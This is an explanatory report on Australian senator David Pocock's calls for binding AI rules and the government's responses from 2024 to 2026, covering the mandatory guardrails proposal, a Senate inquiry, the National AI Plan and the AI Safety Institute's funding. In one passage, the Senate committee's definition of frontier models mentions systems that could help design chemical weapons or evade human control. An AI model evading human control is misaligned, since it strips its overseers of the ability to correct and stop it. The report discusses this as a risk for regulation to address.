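# David Pocock's calls for binding AI rules in Australia and the government's response, 2024 to 2026

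## The 2024 proposal for mandatory AI guardrails and the voluntary standard

David Pocock is an independent Australian senator who has represented the Australian Capital Territory, the territory around Canberra, since the federal election of 21 May 2022, according to OpenAustralia's *Senator David Pocock*. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* list includes him on the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which reported in November 2024. Two years later he wrote a dissenting report to a second inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Communist Party of Australia's *Pocock* (2026). Throughout that period he pressed Anthony Albanese's Labor government to legislate rules for AI. The government proposed such rules in September 2024, set them aside in December 2025, and announced binding standards for frontier AI companies in November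 2026.

Much of the dispute concerns which AI the rules should cover. High-risk AI is AI whose uses or general capabilities could cause serious harm. General-purpose AI means models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks, including ones the developers did not foresee. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Officials focused the 2024 proposal on high-risk and general-purpose AI and did not define frontier AI.

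### From consultation to proposal

Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science from June 2022 to May 2025, oversaw the work. In 2023, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources consulted the public on a discussion paper about safe and responsible AI. The department received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, according to its *Australian Government’s interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*, which the government published on 17 January 2024. In the accompanying release, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic wrote that Australians wanted stronger protections and that the response was aimed at high-risk settings.

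The title of the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024), overstated the government's commitment. The government had promised to consult on the case for a new framework and to consider a voluntary scheme for labelling AI-generated material. It also asked the National AI Centre, a government body that works with industry, to develop a voluntary safety standard.

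A temporary AI Expert Group then advised the department on options for binding rules. Its members included the professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, according to *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) by ADM+S, a research centre with several members in the group. On 5 September 2024 the government released both the voluntary standard and a proposals paper for mandatory guardrails.

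The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) argues for duties that apply before an AI system is released, like those Australia already imposes on medicines and medical devices. Privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and other laws already cover much of the harm that AI can do. But most of them apply after the harm has occurred, and they mostly bind businesses that use AI and place few duties on those that build it. A person whom an automated system has wrongly rejected may also struggle to prove it, because nobody outside the developer can see how the system works. The paper cites the interim response's finding of a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm.

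### Which AI would count as high-risk

A system could fall under the rules because of its use. The department proposed that organisations weigh the risk of harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health or safety, and legal position, including through defamation. They would also weigh the risk of harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. Whether the rules applied would depend on the severity and extent of these risks, judged by who would be harmed, how many people, how likely the harm was, and how well the organisation's precautions worked.

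The department's examples come from the workplace. A tool that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job is high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably is not. Automated rostering is less clear-cut, but could qualify if the software ignored an employee's caring duties. The rostering example shows a weakness of a test based on principles, since an employer could not know whether the guardrails applied until it had done much of the risk assessment they would require. The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses, which are easier to check but can include harmless ones. The department leaned towards principles and asked for views on a list.

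A model could also fall under the rules because of its general capability, regardless of its intended use. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. The paper is inconsistent about which models this covers. One passage limits it to "advanced, highly-capable" general-purpose models. Eleven pages later, the department proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defines to include any model that someone could adapt for a variety of purposes. A small language model from a university laboratory would be covered only under the broader wording.

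The department also asked whether a threshold of computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS, should be used to identify high-risk models. Its glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, whereas the European Union's figure of 10^25 counts the total operations used to train a model. A law would have had to use the European measure for the threshold to work.

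### The ten guardrails and the three ways to enact them

The proposed duties, in plain words, would have required organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles, staff training and a plan for complying with the law;
2. identify risks and reduce them, before release and afterwards;
3. secure their systems, and check the quality, origin and legality of their data;
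4. test models before release and monitor systems in use;
5. make sure that people can understand a system, oversee it and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI, and when content is AI-generated;
7. give people whom a system harms a way to complain or contest the result;
8. share information about data, models and risks with other organisations in the supply chain;
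9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation has met the guardrails, and certify the result.

The department set out three legal options and did not choose between them. Under a domain-specific approach, each regulator would add the guardrails to the laws it already administers. Businesses know those laws, and the government could proceed step by step. But regulators could impose duties before an AI system's release only where current law allows it, and a regulator with other priorities might do nothing.

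A framework law would put the definitions and guardrails in one statute. Its provisions would have no effect until parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with existing penalties. This would fix the inconsistent definitions but not the gaps in regulators' powers. The department also conceded that the duties might not apply to developers.

A standalone AI act would create enforceable duties across the economy, overseen by an independent regulator, either a new one or an existing one with wider powers. To avoid duplication, the department would have let sector laws take precedence wherever they met the same standard, as a Canadian bill proposed to do for medical devices. The main drawbacks are the time and money needed to build the regulator and the work of fitting a new act around existing laws. Any of the three options might have worked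 for ordinary uses of AI in banking or medicine. But frontier model developers belong to no regulated sector, so the choice of option largely determines whether they have any duties.

### A frontier model under the proposal

Suppose parliament has passed a standalone AI act containing the ten guardrails as the department drafted them, and an American company wants to release a new frontier model in Australia. The company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it. A recruitment firm in Sydney builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants.

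The company's heaviest duties apply before it releases the model. It must publish its accountability process and manage the risks of all foreseeable uses by its clients, whereas the recruitment firm need only consider its own uses. It must obtain its training data lawfully, keep child sexual abuse material out of it, and disclose its data sources. Because the model is general-purpose, the company must run adversarial tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, as well as ordinary performance tests. It must also evaluate the model's weights, training data and architecture. If the model is large and state-of-the-art and might develop dangerous capabilities, the company must also tell the Australian government about the training run. Finally, the model must undergo a conformity assessment before it can go on the market.

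When it releases the model, the developer must give the recruitment firm instructions for use and a summary of the model's capabilities, limits and risks. It must also build in ways for people to oversee the model and, where technically feasible, to recognise its output as AI-generated. The recruitment firm must tell applicants that AI is helping to judge them, train the staff who supervise the tool, handle complaints, and report serious failures to the developer. If the firm retrains the model in a way that affects compliance, it may need its own assessment.

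If the same rules were voluntary, the company could still do all of these things, and large developers do some of them anyway. But it could also release the model without an assessment, keep the training run secret, and refuse a request for its test records, and no authority could penalise it. Privacy, copyright and consumer law would still apply, but they would help a rejected applicant only after the event, and the applicant would face the difficulties of proof that led the department to propose the guardrails.

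### The voluntary standard

*Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, a note by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, describes the Voluntary AI Safety Standard as closely aligned with the mandatory proposal. The first nine guardrails cover the same ground in both documents. The proposal's tenth guardrail required a conformity assessment, while the standard's tenth asks organisations to engage with their stakeholders and consider their needs and circumstances, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

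Consultation of that kind is worthwhile, and the department also urged it in the mandatory proposal, but it is a weak substitute for certification. Without the assessment, nobody has to verify that a company has followed the other nine guardrails, and the records it keeps for outside scrutiny might never be examined. A customer can still write the standard into a contract and demand evidence of compliance. This works for a bank buying software from a small supplier, but much less well for a small recruitment firm buying access to a frontier model on the developer's terms. The first edition of the standard was also written mainly for organisations that deploy AI, so it offered the least guidance to the companies that build the most capable models.

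Part of the reason to follow the voluntary standard was that a binding law seemed likely. Conventus Law (2024) told businesses that following the standard would ease their transition once the mandatory requirements took effect, and the department gave the same reason for adopting it early. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the standard with the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which is also voluntary and condenses the ten guardrails into six practices. The incentive to prepare for a binding law faded when the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025.

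### Objections to the draft

Consultation on the proposals paper lasted four weeks and closed on 4 October 2024. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, counted 275 published submissions by 17 October. One of them, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, contains no specific recommendations, but the bank raised concerns about the definition of high-risk AI and pointed to the proposals paper's account of general-purpose AI.

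The text supports the complaint. It introduces general-purpose AI models as AI systems, although a definition on the same page separates the two, with the model as the engine and the system as the product built around it. The definition of a developer is even looser, covering anyone who adapts or combines AI models and applications. Read literally, it would give a bank that connects a bought model to its own software the duties of a developer. The department recognised this problem and asked how much a deployer should be free to change. It also sought views on lighter duties for some general-purpose models and on reducing the burden for small businesses. A bill could have fixed these drafting faults without giving up binding rules.

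The department reported that the "overwhelming view" in the 2023 consultation was that voluntary compliance with Australia's AI ethics principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. For frontier AI, the 2024 draft only partly addressed that concern. It would have required adversarial testing and the disclosure of training runs, and Australian law had no similar requirements. But the department named no test result that would bar a release, saying only that a developer might find risks so severe that it should reconsider deployment. It left open whether developers could carry out their own conformity assessments. Deployers would have to report serious incidents to the developer, but the draft contained no matching duty to report them to a regulator, although the department noted that European law requires this for the riskiest general-purpose models. Penalties were also left undecided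 until the government chose a legal route. When Pocock called for the government to legislate the guardrails immediately, within three months of the proposal, the hardest questions about frontier AI were still open.

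## Pocock's recommendations to the 2024 Senate inquiry and the government's reply

Pocock made that call in November 2024, at the end of a Senate inquiry he had helped start. The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, on a motion that SmartCompany credited to Pocock, David Shoebridge of the Greens and Tim Ayres of Labor. Ayres had become industry minister by the time the government replied. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, which received 245 public submissions and held six hearings, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

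In October 2024 the committee published an interim report on AI in elections. It recommended voluntary codes for labelling AI-generated content before the next federal election, and a review of tougher measures in time for the election after that. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, attached to the report, Pocock asked for mandatory codes and a temporary ban on generative AI in election material. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without AI-generated election material and could hold one more while parliament worked out permanent rules. He pointed to South Korea, which restricts such material in the 90 days before a vote.

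### The committee's case for a dedicated law

The Senate committee's final report followed on 26 November 2024, with 13 recommendations. The first three, in the second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, concern the mandatory guardrails. The committee asked for a standalone AI act, one of the three legal options in the September proposals paper. The act would define high-risk AI by principles and add an open-ended list of examples, including general-purpose models.

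Witnesses had disagreed about whether an act was needed. The Human Rights Law Centre and the Regional Universities Network favoured something like the European Union's AI Act. The Financial Services Council and DIGI, which represents technology companies, preferred to rely on existing laws. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted to adapt those laws first and then legislate for any remaining gaps.

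The committee sided with the supporters of an act. It reasoned that if each regulator added the guardrails to its own laws, the rules would be inconsistent and leave some rights unprotected, and Parliament would have to keep amending many statutes as the technology changed. The committee accepted that a single act might duplicate existing duties, but thought the benefits outweighed this. It added that an act would fit the approaches that the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States had taken or intended to take. This argument was weaker, because only the European Union had an AI act in force. Canada's bill was still before its parliament, Britain had only promised a bill, and the American executive order relied mainly on guidelines.

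Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* that Sheldon called the technology giants pirates and wanted new laws to "rein in big tech". The committee's reasons for listing general-purpose models as high-risk also mostly concern these companies' secrecy, market power, resistance to regulation, and use of copyrighted and personal material without consent. Those are good reasons to regulate Google, Meta and Amazon, but they do not show that every general-purpose model is high-risk. When companies complained about the cost, the committee answered that anyone able to build such a model could afford to comply, which is true of Google but much less so of a university laboratory or a start-up.

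The chapter also covers frontier models, which the committee defined as general-purpose systems that could be dangerous, for example by helping to design chemical weapons or evading human control. The committee made no separate recommendation about them.

Two senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, disagreed with the majority. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted a standalone act only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They argued that an act would hold back private businesses at a time when productivity was barely growing. They also thought a list of high-risk uses was redundant because robust principles would already cover those uses.

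The redundancy argument works for a recruitment tool, whose purpose an official can check against a principle, but less well for a language model, which has many uses, most of them harmless. Naming such models in the act would settle whether their developers had duties. McGrath and Reynolds also called the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy a disgrace, although their dissent discusses the proposals paper the government had published in September. Wanting quicker action is consistent with wanting narrower laws. But they proposed no amendment that would make a developer test a model before releasing it, although they named corporations, privacy and consumer law as possible areas for reform.

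### "Further, faster"

Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, his comments on the final report, supported everything the chair had recommended but wrote that some of it needed to go "further, faster". He asked the government to:

1. prioritise a bill for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period;
2. prioritise its electoral communications bill, amended to ban AI in electoral material before the next federal election;
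3. fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget;
4. urgently bring forward a bill to strengthen copyright law and clarify how it applies to generative AI, and pay for a copyright register and more enforcement.

Pocock's guardrails recommendation called for legislation "to mandate how AI is used in high-risk settings". His argument for it did not mention frontier models, and he did not choose between the three legal options. He backed a standalone act and treating general-purpose models as high-risk only by endorsing the chair's recommendations, to which he added a deadline.

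The timetable was very tight. Pocock was writing as parliament entered its last sitting week of 2024, which he thought might also be its last before an election. Officials would have had the summer to turn a consultation paper with many open questions into a bill. A complete act on that timetable would probably have been poor, but Pocock asked only for the government to introduce a bill. Even an imperfect draft would have given companies and critics a definite text to debate.

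Pocock relied on Tom Rogers, a former electoral commissioner, to support the electoral ban. Rogers had told the committee that deepfakes were spreading at an accelerating rate, but that electoral law did not regulate the content of properly authorised political advertisements. The government's bill would have required labels on digitally created or modified material. McGrath and Reynolds objected that the bill did not define AI, and that a broad definition could cover predictive text and routine image editing. Their objection is even stronger against a ban, because a campaign can label every leaflet but cannot easily avoid all software that uses AI.

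On copyright, the committee had mostly recommended more consultation, though it also recommended requiring developers to disclose and pay for the copyrighted works in their training data. Pocock wanted a bill immediately. He took the idea of a register from the Music Council of Australia and the call for stronger enforcement from the Australian Recording Industry Association.

### The safety centre and frontier risk

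Pocock addressed frontier risk in his recommendation for a safety centre. He quoted Greg Sadler, chief executive of Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on AI safety, who had appeared before the committee on 16 August 2024. Sadler praised the National AI Centre but said that its work promoting adoption competed with attention to safety. He wanted an institute like Britain's, "tasked specifically to think about these frontier safety risks". Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists three jobs for the institute: evaluating advanced systems, driving research into their safety, and working with similar institutes abroad.

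Pocock had taken up the subject at the August hearing. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, he was concerned that Husic was creating temporary expert bodies but had taken no steps towards a permanent institute. After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on theirs, he said, "That seems very doable to me." Sadler was also the spokesman for Australians for AI Safety, so this is a campaigner's account of the hearing. The campaign added that Australia had committed at a summit in Seoul that May to "create or expand" such institutes, and that Husic had not said how it would do so.

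The complaint about temporary bodies was only partly fair. The AI Expert Group was temporary, but the 2024–25 budget included money for a permanent advisory body to continue its work, according to the Australian Senate chapter. That body's job, however, was to advise on AI capability and regulation. Nobody in the government was responsible for testing frontier models, which requires specialist staff and access to the models.

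The committee noted the calls for a safety institute but did not recommend one, so Pocock asked for more than the chair did, as well as for faster action. His proposal still fell well short of regulation. He did not ask for the centre to have the power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and the government could create it without passing any law. A centre and a guardrails act would have been more useful together, because the act could require developers to test their models while the centre's staff judged whether the tests were any good. Pocock listed the two separately and did not make this connection.

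### Reasons for haste and reasons for law

Most of Pocock's reasons for the guardrails bill are reasons to act quickly. As AI use grows, any harm from weak rules will reach more people if the government waits, but this growth does not show that the rules must be binding. The consultation had ended, which removed one excuse for delay, but it had closed less than eight weeks earlier, and officials still had to resolve the problems respondents had raised.

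His complaint that the government had ignored the interim report was even weaker. The committee had asked for voluntary codes before the next election, and Pocock objected that "no such legislation has been introduced", although voluntary codes do not need legislation. He also complained that the government had not acted on the proposed review of electoral deepfakes, but the committee had requested that review less than two months earlier and set its deadline at the election after next.

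The evasive testimony from Google, Meta and Amazon is different, because it concerns what companies do when no law compels them. The Australian Senate report gives the details:

- Amazon's head of public policy for Australia and New Zealand confirmed that the company used some voice recordings from its Alexa devices to improve the service. He promised to say what share, and never did. Asked about content from services such as Kindle and Audible, the company answered that it does not disclose specific sources of its training data.
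- The committee gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training AI. Google replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data, and referred the senators to its privacy policy.
- Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp, or say whether the photographs it used included pictures of children that adults had posted.

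If three of the world's largest companies will not tell a parliamentary committee what they train their models on, they are unlikely to tell a small customer. This supports a legal duty to disclose. Pocock made a related point, that governments should not leave social media companies to assess and regulate content themselves. The committee also had evidence from outside the hearings, a May 2024 study in which Stanford University researchers scored leading models on 100 indicators of transparency. OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Titan all scored below 50.

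But the senators asked about privacy and copyright. The answers contain little about whether the companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, so they support the guardrails on data and disclosure much better than those on testing and certification. Pocock could have made a stronger argument for the testing and certification guardrails. The government had conceded in a January 2024 document that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred, and that its regulatory framework did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models. Pocock cited the document, but only as a step in the timetable.

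### The reply of April 2026

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its formal response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report. By then Australia had held a federal election, and the government had published the National AI Plan, which much of the response draws on. Officials grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which ones the government accepted or rejected.

The government's response answers the committee's first three recommendations, several others, and Pocock's calls for guardrails and a safety centre together. On legislation, it says that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", which amounts to refusing both the standalone act and Pocock's bill. The government did not say how to define high-risk AI or whether to include general-purpose models, only that it was "considering where further action will be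 needed" as frontier capabilities emerged. On the need for a new act, the Labor government ended up closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the report of the committee, which a Labor senator had chaired.

Pocock's recommendation for a safety centre fared better. The government had provided $29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute that would monitor and test frontier models. It wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator", which is consistent with his 2024 request. But AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that Pocock asked Ayres at Senate estimates why the institute would receive modest funding compared with its British and Canadian counterparts.

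His other two requests had mixed results. On elections, the government promised to "consider any changes to electoral laws" after a parliamentary committee had finished reviewing the 2025 election, the one Pocock had wanted to protect. A government taskforce had found that AI did not interfere with the running of that election and probably did not damage trust in the result. This suggests that his fears were exaggerated for 2025, though it does not settle whether deepfakes misled individual voters. On copyright, the government repeated that it was "not considering a text and data mining exception", which would have let developers copy works for training without permission. It was also consulting on licensing and on a cheaper way to pursue small claims, but it did not offer the bill or the register that Pocock had asked for.

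The government had passed or promised some binding rules. It amended the criminal code in August 2024 to clarify that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers images made with AI. From December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act would have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions. The government had also promised a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to prevent a range of online harms and might cover some chatbots. None of these measures clearly requires the developer of a frontier model to test it before release. The government had found existing laws insufficient in January 2024, and it did not explain why they were now an adequate foundation.

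On Pocock's own reasons, the government treated the growing use of AI mainly as something to encourage, noting that 40 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted it. It did not report what the 2024 consultation on the guardrails had found. The time the government took to reply was better evidence for his complaint about slowness than the examples he had chosen. The response does not mention the testimony of Google, Meta and Amazon. The committee had also asked for a law requiring developers to be open about the copyrighted works in their training data, but the government did not commit to introducing one.

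## The National AI Plan and the decision against a standalone AI act

The government's position in the Senate in April 2026 came from its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. The government had begun retreating from mandatory guardrails months before the plan, while Ed Husic was still minister. It paused work on them early in 2025 because the new Trump administration was moving in the opposite direction, the journalist James Riley reported in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*. Husic still said during that year's election campaign that a re-elected Labor government would prioritise the guardrails, according to InnovationAus' *Husic says AI regulation a priority for re-elected govt*.

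Labor won the election, but Husic lost his post in a deal between party factions. He left office on 12 May 2025, according to the archive note on the official transcript of his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*. Tim Ayres succeeded him. In June, Husic told a conference that Australia should have "at least our own AI Act", though he did not know whether it would happen in that parliamentary term, InnovationAus reported.

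A year later, Husic gave ABC News (2026) a blunter account. He said the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump" because Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking its social media laws and it wanted to avoid another fight. Ayres denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision. He cited the law restricting under-16s' access to social media as proof that Labor would regulate big technology companies. That law is consistent with either account, since a government already in one dispute with Washington might well avoid a second. The reported pause supports Husic's explanation, although he was the minister at the time. It also counts against the view of Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, that the proposal "evaporated" when Ayres took over.

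### The Productivity Commission's advice

In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its submission on the guardrails proposal, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, rejected a standalone act. It wanted officials to ask first whether existing law covers a risk, then whether an amendment could close the gap, and only then whether a new law would bring a net benefit. It also wanted them to compare AI with the real alternative, so that a self-driving car, for instance, would be judged against a competent human driver rather than a standard of zero deaths. The commission advised waiting to regulate general-purpose models, because rules based on speculative harms would probably be either ineffective or too restrictive.

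The Productivity Commission's interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* added weight to this advice in August 2025. The commission accepted AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, and asked the government to pause the guardrails until agencies had reviewed the gaps in existing law. It also estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to economic activity over ten years, though this figure does not measure what the guardrails would cost.

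The same month, Treasurer Jim Chalmers said the government would review the gaps before looking at an AI act, according to InnovationAus' *News Wrap*. On 20 August, Startup Daily (2025) wrote that the government was reportedly moving to drop the act and that Labor MPs were split over it. When an interviewer asked Ayres to guarantee legislation that term, he acknowledged that the law might have to change but gave equal emphasis to improving regulators' capability.

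Eight days after the plan came out, the commission submitted its final report, also called *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It welcomed the government's change of course and gave three objections to the mandatory guardrails:

- They would apply to every high-risk use, whatever existing law already did about the risk.
- They would treat all general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
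- They would regulate processes, such as testing and risk management, and so would not directly prevent harm.

The objection about existing law is the strongest. The Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates makers of AI medical devices, and a second set of similar requirements would add cost for little benefit. Under the 2024 proposal, equivalent sector laws would have applied instead, but nobody had yet worked out which laws qualified. The complaint about ChatGPT is weaker, because faults in the most widely used models affect the most people. The objection to process rules would also apply to regulation that the commission accepts. Australia requires car models to meet design rules before anyone can import them, and the commission cites this as a case where the government judged technology-neutral law insufficient. Checks before release can catch faults in cars and AI models before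 they hurt anyone, though they cannot guarantee safety.

Amazon and other businesses that gave evidence generally wanted the government to finish the reviews first. Unions, child-safety groups and Good Ancestors disagreed. The Human Technology Institute, a research body, suggested a quick review of the gaps to guide reform of existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The commission replied that officials would then be designing the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other regulation.

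The commission left open the possibility of mandatory guardrails. Agencies had completed reviews of consumer law, health care and medical devices, and the commission wanted the remaining reviews to begin immediately. An AI-specific law could follow if gaps remained. But the commission assigned each review to the agency that knew the field, and no such agency exists for companies that train frontier models, so the largest gap might never have been reviewed.

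### What became of the ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has three goals: to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. In the chapter on the third goal, *Keep Australians safe*, the government leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field, promises targeted changes to the law as harms emerge, and assigns a new AI Safety Institute to warn and advise the regulators.

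The targeted changes were modest. The government was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people, and would consult the states on "minor opportunities" to clarify consumer law. It was also working to modernise the Privacy Act and reviewing AI in health care.

The chapter does not mention the ten guardrails, but it does recommend their voluntary successor, the six practices in the *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The government also encourages parts of some guardrails, such as high-quality data, clear documentation of how developers built a system, and labels, watermarks and metadata for AI-generated content. The chapter has no equivalent of the duties that would have been most demanding for a frontier developer: adversarial testing before release, notice to the government of large training runs, and the conformity assessment.

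At the launch, a journalist asked whether existing law could keep up with the technology now that the guardrails were gone. According to the official transcript, *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*, Ayres replied that the National AI Centre had released "not mandatory guardrails, but guardrails for business adoption". Asked what would make the government intervene, he said that the institute and the security agencies would monitor developments, and that ministers would "not hesitate to crack down hard when it's required". The safety chapter contains a similar promise and also gives no threshold for intervention. The government presented its approach as giving business certainty, but did not specify what would lead to a new law.

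The law firm MinterEllison told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone act and no mandatory guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* Weatherall had been on the government's AI Expert Group. The Coalition's O’Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) complained in *TIM AYRES’ EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS* that the plan gave unions a larger role in workplaces.

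### Existing laws or a new act

The government had a good case against a standalone act for most uses of AI. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice, and that law will not go out of date when the software changes. The medicines regulator understands medical devices better than a new AI regulator would. Its 2025 review found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending. A general act written early could also regulate the wrong things. Ayres told ABC News that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an act developed in 2026 would meet the challenges of 2027, let alone 2030.

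The critics' main reply is that relying on existing law means acting too late. Digital Rights Watch, a group that campaigns for rights online, objected in its *Media Release* (2025) to the government's lack of desire to regulate large companies' systems "before they harm people". For example, Parliament created the deepfake offence of 2024, which the Productivity Commission holds up as a model of technology-neutral law, after cheap AI tools had already spread such images. Late action may be good enough when a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, because the bank can reverse the decision and pay compensation. The commission made the same distinction in 2024, writing that existing law may be adequate for harms that are "reversible and compensable". A chemical weapon designed with a model's help, one of the dangers the Senate committee had in mind, would cause harm that can't be reversed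 or compensated.

Existing laws also place few duties on the companies that build models, as the department had pointed out in 2024. ADM+S told the commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that any existing law is very hard to apply. The commission answered that liability problems vary too much for one set of rules to solve. That is a fair answer about who should pay after an accident, but it leaves developers with no duty to act beforehand.

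Ayres's worry about laws going out of date also applies to existing laws. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News that Australian privacy law was "dangerously out of date" because most of it predates the internet. If an act passed in 2026 would be out of date by 2030, the government needed to explain why much older statutes would not be. Parliament can also leave an act's technical detail to standards that a regulator updates.

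The government could have passed a narrow AI law instead of choosing between ten guardrails for all high-risk AI and no new law. The commission found that jurisdictions producing about 35 per cent of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had passed broad AI laws. Those producing 16 per cent had passed narrow ones, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the rest had passed none. A law like California's would avoid most of the duplication the commission feared, because it would cover only developers that no sector regulator supervises. The government did not turn to binding rules for those developers until November 2026.

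### An institute without statutory powers

Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. A week later, the *National AI Plan* put the institute's funding at $29.9 million. According to AAP, the institute replaced an advisory body announced in 2024 whose expected work included developing the mandatory guardrails.

The government's first description of the AI Safety Institute's role was the most ambitious. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton promised the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Under the National AI Plan, the institute would only support existing regulators in ensuring compliance. By February 2026 officials were advising Charlton that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers". Their briefing is in *Establishing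 the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of documents that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law.

The institute is a branch of the department and no statute gives it powers, so it can ask a company for access to a model but cannot compel the company to provide it. An existing regulator might use its own powers to demand information and then seek the institute's advice, but only on matters within that regulator's remit.

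Officials designed the AI Safety Institute with four teams. One tracks emerging risks and harms, another evaluates the advanced systems the institute obtains, a third advises agencies and regulators, and the fourth handles requests from those bodies and checks whether they have acted on known risks. The institute's *About us* page describes joint exercises with other countries that have examined how AI works in different languages and whether AI agents create risks of data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. According to the ADM+S Centre, the institute is also working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks of many agents interacting.

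The government cooperates with frontier AI companies through memorandums of understanding. Anthropic signed one in April 2026, and ABC News describes it as not binding.

Officials had planned to start in-house testing of frontier models by 30 April 2026. The AI Safety Institute became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

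### Pocock and Ayres at Senate estimates

Pocock, who had asked for a national safety centre in 2024, questioned Ayres about the institute at Senate estimates the same day. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) lists both men at the hearing. AAP reports that Pocock compared the institute's budget with those of the British and Canadian institutes and asked why the government had not publicly announced Kate Conroy's appointment as general manager for AI governance.

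Conroy had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. ABC News (2026) described her in May as an AI ethics specialist, rather than a technical specialist or a former regulator. She has a doctorate in philosophy, had introduced rules for managing AI risks in the Queensland government, and co-wrote a framework for governments' use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. That background suits an institute whose main job is to advise other agencies. It also means that the institute's testing of frontier models depends heavily on the technical staff it can hire.

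AAP gives the three budgets over different periods, so the totals are not directly comparable. Dividing each by its number of years gives these averages:

| Institute | Budget reported by AAP | Average per year | Multiple of Australia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | about $7.5 million | 1 |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million | 1.3 |
| Britain | $120 million a year | $120 million | 16 |

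AAP does not state the currency of the foreign figures, so the multiples are approximate. Australian funding also starts below its average, at only $3.5 million for the 2025–26 financial year. The gap with Canada is small, and since Canada has about half as many people again, the two countries spend similar amounts per head. But testing a frontier model costs no less in a small country than in a large one, so Australia's smaller population does not justify the gap with Britain.

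Pocock told the hearing that the government was "really out of step with most Australians when it comes to AI". Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute would grow stronger over time. He pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes sit inside government departments, as Australia's does. This was a reasonable defence of the institute's structure, but Pocock had asked about its funding. AAP did not report any explanation from Ayres for the unannounced appointment.

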